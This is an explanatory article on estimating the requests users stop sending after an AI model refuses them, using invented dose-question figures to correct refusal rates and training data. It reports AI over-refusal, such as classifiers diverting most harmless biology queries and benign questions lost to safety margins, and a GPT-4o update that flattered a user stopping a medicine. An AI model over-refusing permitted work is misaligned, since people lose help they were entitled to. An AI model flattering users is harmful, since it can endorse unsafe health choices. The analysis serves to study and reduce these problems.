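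The analyst should report sampling error separately, because it comes from the size of the samples and not from these assumptions. The survey's original 56%, for example, had an interval from 38% to 80%. If the analyst widens the range to include sampling error, readers should be able to see how much each source of uncertainty contributes.

They should also see how the range moves when an assumption changes. The comparison assumes that users of the other service ask all the dose questions they want to. If those users have also stopped sending half of theirs, the comparison's estimate rises from 15,460 missing questions a week to 45,900, which is nearly three times the top of the range.

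That seems implausible, because users who were notified of the change sent only about twice as many dose questions as expected. But many of them may have ignored the notice. The analyst could report 45,900 as a separate scenario, since stretching the main range to include it would make the range almost useless, and leaving it out would hide how much the estimate depends on one assumption. The analyst could also survey the other service's users to find out whether they hold back questions.

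### Try the method where nothing should be missing

The analyst can test each method on a kind of request that the assistant has always handled well, such as recipes. Users have no reason to hold these back, so a sound method should estimate that almost none are missing.

Suppose the version change implies 2% missing recipe requests, the survey 3% and the comparison with the other service 25% (these figures are also invented). The first two are close enough to zero to need no correction. The 25% suggests that people prefer the other service for reasons unrelated to refusals. If this preference affects dose questions in the same proportion, dividing the expected 30,460 dose questions by 1.25 corrects for it and gives about 24,370. The shortfall then drops from 103% of the questions received to 62%.

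The lower end of the range also comes from the comparison, so it needs the same correction. If the other service would normally receive 25% more dose questions, and all the missing ones went there, only about 5,200 are missing, or 35%.

The company can also test the notice by telling a random group of users that the assistant is good at recipes, which has been true all along. If these users then send 10% more recipe requests than other users, some of the response to the earlier notice was probably due to the reminder itself. Dividing the number of dose questions from users who received the earlier notice by 1.1 lowers that notice's estimate from 105% to 86%. The range becomes 35% to 86%, or about 5,200 to 12,900 questions a week.

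Results from recipe requests may not apply to requests about medicines, which people are more likely to find embarrassing. The analyst should repeat the test with other subjects, including private ones such as debt. If the results vary from 5% to 40%, the estimate's range should reflect that spread rather than rely on a single correction of 25%.

A method that never finds anything missing would also pass this test. To rule that out, the analyst can remove some requests from the data and check whether the method detects the loss. Wang, Gu and colleagues did this with grocery sales. They hid sales from hours when products were in stock, in a pattern that resembled real shortages, and tried seven ways of filling the gaps. One method's total was 1.4% too high, another's was 12% too high, and the other five were between 13% and 60% too low. All seven used the same records, so a method can be badly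 wrong even with good data.

The analyst could delete every recipe request that a random 30% of users sent to the chatbot after a certain date, then rerun the comparison with the other service. If its estimate isn't roughly the number deleted, the comparison won't be reliable for requests about doses either. Real users don't stop asking at random, so the analyst should also test deleting requests mainly from older people or from those who ask most often.

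### Predict the effect of a release

The strongest test is to predict what will happen when the assistant improves. Before the company extends its new rule to the other countries, the analyst writes down a prediction of how many dose questions current users will send three months later, assuming the company tells them about the change. The analyst also fixes the counting method in advance, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result.

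In the invented example, other requests are growing by 10% over three months, so without any missing demand, the 15,000 weekly dose questions would grow to 16,500. The estimates imply these forecasts:

| Assumption (invented) | Forecast of dose questions a week |
|---|---|
| Nothing is missing | 16,500 |
| Adjusted survey, 61% | 26,600 |
| Other service, corrected using recipes, 62% | 26,800 |
| Other service, uncorrected, 103% | 33,500 |
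| Whole range, 35% to 86% | 22,200 to 30,700 |

If users send 28,000, the result falls within the range and is much closer to the corrected comparison than to the uncorrected one, which supports the correction based on recipes. It doesn't help much in choosing between the survey and the corrected comparison, because their forecasts are almost the same. Because the range is so wide, a result inside it only modestly supports the method as a whole, so it helps to record each forecast separately.

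A result of 18,000 would be far below the range, but it wouldn't prove that few questions were missing. The analyst should first check that the assistant now answers dose questions in those countries and that users saw the notice. If both are true, the estimates were probably too high. A result of 45,000 would suggest either that the other service had also lost many questions or that people were trying out the new version. If the number then fell week after week, the second explanation would be more likely.

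The company should make a new forecast for each later release and keep the old ones, including those that failed. If forecasts based on the survey underestimate the rise three times in a row, the analyst has a reason to adjust the next one upwards. With only one release, the analyst can't tell whether an error was due to the method or to something unusual about that month.

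## Correct refusal rates and training prompts for the missing requests

The company in the invented running example now estimates that its current users hold back between 5,200 and 12,900 dose questions a week. It can use this estimate to correct the refusal rate and the number of dose questions in its next model's training prompts, both of which it had taken straight from the logs.

### Add the missing requests to the refusal rate

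The assistant receives 1,000,000 requests a week. Of these, 15,000 are about doses, and it refuses 1,500 of them, or 0.15% of all requests. To include the people who didn't ask, the analyst adds the missing questions to both parts of the fraction:

unserved rate = (refused + missing) / (received + missing)

| Missing dose questions a week (invented) | Unserved share of all requests | Unserved share of dose questions |
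|---|---|---|
| 0 (the log alone) | 0.15% | 10% |
| 5,200 (low end of the corrected range) | 0.7% | 33% |
| 8,400 (survey, unadjusted) | 1.0% | 42% |
| 12,900 (high end of the corrected range) | 1.4% | 52% |
| 15,460 (other service, uncorrected) | 1.7% | 56% |

The estimated rate is 1.0% to 1.7% in the unadjusted survey and the uncorrected comparison, and 0.7% to 1.4% in the corrected range. Even the lowest estimate is more than four times the rate in the log. The last column is more useful to whoever is responsible for answers about medicines, because it excludes the 985,000 other requests.

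The unserved rate includes the missing questions, which the assistant never refused and might mostly have answered, so it is not a refusal rate. If the assistant had refused 10% of the missing questions, as it does with the questions it receives, its refusal rate with everybody asking would be 0.2% to 0.3% of all requests. The real figure is probably higher, because the people the assistant refuses most often are the most likely to give up. An analyst should use the unserved rate to judge how much use people are losing, and the refusal rate with everybody asking to judge how strict the model is.

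### What a live rate leaves out

Developers sometimes publish rates from live traffic. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for requests about subjects such as cyberattacks and biology. When a classifier triggers, an older Claude model answers instead, and the user is told. This fallback, as Anthropic calls it, is milder than a refusal, but a biologist who wanted the new model's help still doesn't get it.

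The 5% includes justified fallbacks as well as false alarms, so it isn't an over-refusal rate. It also averages over subjects with very different rates. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. That is consistent with a 5% overall rate because biology makes up a small part of what people ask. To use invented figures, if biology accounted for 3% of sessions and the safeguards caught 90% of those, it would add only 2.7 percentage points to the overall rate.

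The denominator counts only the sessions that people started with Fable 5, so it leaves out biologists who heard about the restrictions and went elsewhere. If more of them leave, the rate falls. A little evidence suggests that some customers reacted this way. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). But his customers had already chosen a service that makes switching easy, and he gave no numbers.

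Counting fallbacks can also make a real improvement look smaller than it is. Anthropic says its August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Suppose users held 1,000 biology sessions a week before the update, and 900 triggered a fallback. The update would cut that to 135. If people heard about the change and held three times as many biology sessions, there would be 405 fallbacks, a drop of only 55%. A manager might conclude that the update had fallen well short of its target, when the extra fallbacks came from people returning.

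Before releasing a model, OpenAI forecasts how often it will produce some kinds of forbidden content. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, researchers took past ChatGPT conversations and had the new model rewrite the last reply. They estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break the company's harassment policy. A developer could forecast refusals in the same way, but the forecast would leave out the same people as the log does. OpenAI's method also leaves out users who don't let the company use their data to improve models, and people with private questions about medicines may be especially likely to opt out.

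### Use fixed tests, but choose the weights

A fixed test doesn't depend on who is still asking. XSTest and OR-Bench, for example, are collections of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and a developer can give them to every new model. Wizwand's *Over-refusal Evaluation on XSTest (test)*, a leaderboard, lists refusal rates of 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.2% for GPT-5. With a setting called safety steering turned on, the rates were 7.4% and 12.2%. (The leaderboard is a weak source. It dates these results to February 2025, before either model came out.)

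Nobody chose these prompts to match what a particular service's users need, so a model can do well on them and still refuse most questions about kidney disease and painkillers. A test can also miss the part of the product that does the refusing. In its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic reported very low rates of over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias, while the classifiers were diverting most biology requests to another model.

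Harmful and harmless prompts need separate scores. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences for danger and counted how often each refused to engage. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the benign sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%. Most of the difference between these two models came from benign sequences. Their overall refusal rates, which would be about 60% and 42% on an equal mix, would hide this and might make Sonnet seem simply more cautious.

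Developers also build tests from real conversations, but tend to pick hard ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the error rates on its challenging examples are "not representative of average production traffic". The card reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models, but shows the result only in a chart.

An analyst can combine a fixed test with the estimate of missing demand. Suppose the test finds that the assistant refuses 5% of questions about a single medicine and 55% of questions about combinations. Combinations make up 10% of the dose questions in the log, so the expected refusal rate is

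0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 55% = 10%

which matches the log. But a survey suggests that half of the missing questions are about combinations. With about 9,000 missing questions, near the middle of the range, combinations would make up 25% of all dose questions, and the expected rate rises to

0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 55% = 17.5%

This is a better estimate of how often the assistant would refuse if everyone asked, because it doesn't depend on the missing questions resembling the ones in the log.

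### Decide which requests to serve

The strongest reason not to act on these numbers straight away is that some of the missing requests should not come back. A refusal has worked if it discourages someone who wants to poison a relative. The analyst therefore has to separate over-refusals from refusals that prevent harm before the company tries to bring any requests back.

Pharmacists and safety staff can read a sample of the 1,500 refused questions. Suppose they estimate from it that the assistant could have answered 1,200 of the 1,500 without harm. Nobody can read the missing questions, so the reviewers must use substitutes, such as questions from diaries or from people who returned during a trial. If they judge that 10% of these deserve a refusal, the share of requests that go unserved without good reason is 0.6% to 1.3%. However, people who mean harm are unlikely to record their questions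 in a diary, so 10% may be too low. At 30%, the range would be 0.5% to 1.0%.

Reviewers will often disagree about a single question. "How many of these tablets are too many?" might come from a parent whose child has opened the packet or from someone thinking about suicide. The Astra system card describes tests of conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, though the whole conversation may. Reviewers should therefore see the whole conversation where one exists. They should also be able to choose a response between a full answer and a refusal, such as stating the safe limit and asking whether anyone has taken more.

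Some refusals deliberately block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic says its biology classifier blocks a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign, because a classifier that let them all through would also miss more dangerous ones. After the August update, Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model. A question about how much paracetamol damages the liver is close to toxicology, so a margin like this could easily catch it.

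OpenAI has made a similar choice about teenagers. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that ChatGPT won't give them practical information about weapons, even when a question appears harmless. Many of the teenagers who then stop asking will have had innocent reasons for their questions. Those questions still count as missing demand if a well-designed assistant could have answered them safely, but that doesn't oblige OpenAI to answer them.

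The estimate shows how many harmless questions a safety margin discourages, in addition to the requests it causes the chatbot to refuse. A margin that causes 200 refusals a week may seem to do little harm. If it also discourages 3,000 harmless questions, the company may decide that narrowing the margin is worth the work, or that the protection is worth the loss. Either way, it should report requests lost to the margin separately from those lost to plain mistakes.

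### Find prompts that the log doesn't contain

After deciding which questions the assistant should answer, the company can change the prompts it uses for preference training. A random sample of 10,000 prompts from its log would contain about 150 dose questions. If people also sent the missing questions, a sample of the same size would contain 200 to 275 (or 230 to 300 using the unadjusted survey and the uncorrected comparison). The reviewers would remove some of these or mark them for refusal.

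The 150 dose questions in the sample came from people who kept asking, and only 15 are about combinations of medicines. The simplest way to reach, say, 240 is to copy some of the 150 at random, but that would raise the number about combinations only to 24. If half of the 90 missing prompts should be about combinations, the sample needs 60 such questions. Copying also adds no new wordings, so the model would see the same 15 questions more often and learn little about the ones people had stopped asking.

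The number 240 is only a starting point. It matches the mix of requests that people would send, which may not be the best mix for teaching a model something it does badly. A developer trying to fix a serious error might reasonably include 1,000 questions about combinations.

The prompts also won't help unless the people who compare answers follow the new policy. If their instructions still favour refusing questions about doses, extra prompts will teach the model to refuse more of them. When Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier, it first rewrote the rules to describe benign uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training data and retrained the classifier.

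New prompts have three obvious sources. The first is people who stopped asking. They know what they wanted, and they may mention details that nobody else would think of, such as having lost the leaflet or being too embarrassed to phone the pharmacy. The company could ask survey participants to type their question as they would have typed it to the assistant, though they may tidy it up or leave out the part that embarrassed them.

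Pharmacists and other specialists hear questions that never reach a chatbot, can recognise the dangerous ones, and are the best people to judge the answers. However, they may write prompts that are too complete. A pharmacist would include the patient's age, weight and kidney function, while a real user might write "can i take another one". If the model trains mainly on complete questions, it will get little practice at asking for missing details.

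Language models can produce thousands of prompts cheaply, including some about rare combinations of medicines. OpenAI tested its voice model GPT-Live with prompts generated from its safety policies, to cover situations that are rare or hard to sample. OpenAI cautions that the results don't show how the model performs across all its traffic. Training prompts generated this way have the same weakness, because a model working from a policy will produce questions that the people who wrote the policy thought of. It makes more sense to use models to vary questions that people have supplied than to rely on them to predict what people want to know.

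### What happens when prompts don't match

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured how training a model on one set of users' prompts and then serving another can worsen its answers. They trained three small open models to imitate the replies of OpenAI's models to English prompts from WildChat. For each test, they compared two versions of a model, one trained on prompts from the same period, place or kind of user as the test prompts, and the other on prompts from a different one. GPT-4o judged which version gave the better answer.

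| How the training prompts differed from the test prompts (Seegmiller and Preum) | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier period | 44% | 37% |
| Different kind of user | 87% | 2% |
| Different place | 88% | 1% |

The rest were mostly ties. The paper's abstract describes the overall result as a "73% average loss", meaning that the mismatched model lost 73% of the comparisons. This figure doesn't measure how much worse its answers were, since a model whose answers were always slightly worse would lose every comparison.

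The comparison between kinds of user is the most relevant to the dose example. Seegmiller and Preum grouped users by how early they appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent a day. They noticed that heavy users tended to repeat templates, while light users asked about a wider range of topics. People who gave up on dose questions may differ in similar ways from those who persisted, which is a good reason not to rely on the persistent users' prompts.

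The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to the company's case. By one of the paper's main measures, prompts from different kinds of user resembled each other slightly more than prompts from different periods did, yet the mismatched model lost about twice as often. This may be partly because, in the comparison over time, the matched model's training data also covered the earlier months, so the two models had more in common. Repeated templates could also have helped the matched models, since a heavy user's training and test prompts might be nearly identical. Every training prompt for the mismatched models came from the wrong group, whereas the company is considering changing about 1% of its sample.

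The company could run a smaller version of the experiment itself. It would train one copy of its model with extra prompts from people who stopped asking, another with prompts from pharmacists and a third with prompts from a language model. Then it would test all three on the first questions about doses from people who came back after the trial. Pharmacists would judge the answers without knowing which model produced them. The training data should not include any of these people's questions.

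### Tell users, and test the notice

Hicke and Tomlinson call for proactive interventions because users may not discover on their own what an assistant can usefully do. Anthropic's August post serves as one by telling users that they should see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms or lab results, and which professional subjects remain restricted. Stating the limits matters because someone who returns after a notice and gets another refusal may be harder to persuade to come back again.

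No published experiment appears to have tested whether such notices bring requests back. A company could test this by randomly assigning accounts to see no notice, a general reminder about the assistant, or a notice that the assistant now answers questions about doses.

| Group (invented, 20,000 accounts each) | Asked about a dose within four weeks |
|---|---|
| No notice | 3.0% |
| General reminder | 3.3% |
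| Notice about doses | 4.5% |

The news about doses accounts for 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.4, and the reminder alone for perhaps 0.3. The analyst should compare everyone assigned to each group, including people who never opened the message. Interested people are more likely to read it, so comparing only readers would mix the effect of the notice with the effect of their interest. If a quarter of the group read the notice and it had no effect on the rest, its effect on readers was about four times as large, or 4.8 points.

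Small tests are likely to miss an effect of this size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 4%, a company needs about 5,300 accounts in each group.

A company can also use the remaining refusals to tell users what the assistant does answer. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and found that most of them usually justified their refusals on ethical grounds, which puts the blame on the user. It suggests that the way a model refuses may affect what people ask later, but didn't measure this. A company could test it by randomly varying the wording when the assistant has to refuse a dose question. Some users might see only that the assistant can't help, while others also see which questions about medicines it does answer. If the second group asks more of those questions over the next month, the plain refusal was discouraging people from asking them.

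### Check that people are better off

A rise in dose questions shows that people came back, but not that the answers helped them. Longer conversations don't show that either. Someone may write six messages because the first five replies were confusing. Kireyev also warns against optimising for engagement.

Users' approval can mislead as well. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users. One user said on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it had given too much weight to immediate feedback such as thumbs-up ratings. The same article shows that shorter, less flattering replies aren't necessarily better. When OpenAI made the free version of ChatGPT briefer in October 2026, its score on HealthBench,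 the company's test of answers to health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100.

Pharmacists should therefore check a random sample of the new answers, and the company should ask some users a few days later what they did. The company should also track the number of errors, not only the error rate. Suppose that 5% of the assistant's answers about doses contain a serious mistake. Before the change, it answered 13,500 of these questions a week and made 675 such mistakes. If it answers 24,000 a week after people return, it will make 1,200. The company has probably helped the returning people if most of them had been guessing, but made them less safe if most had been asking a pharmacist.
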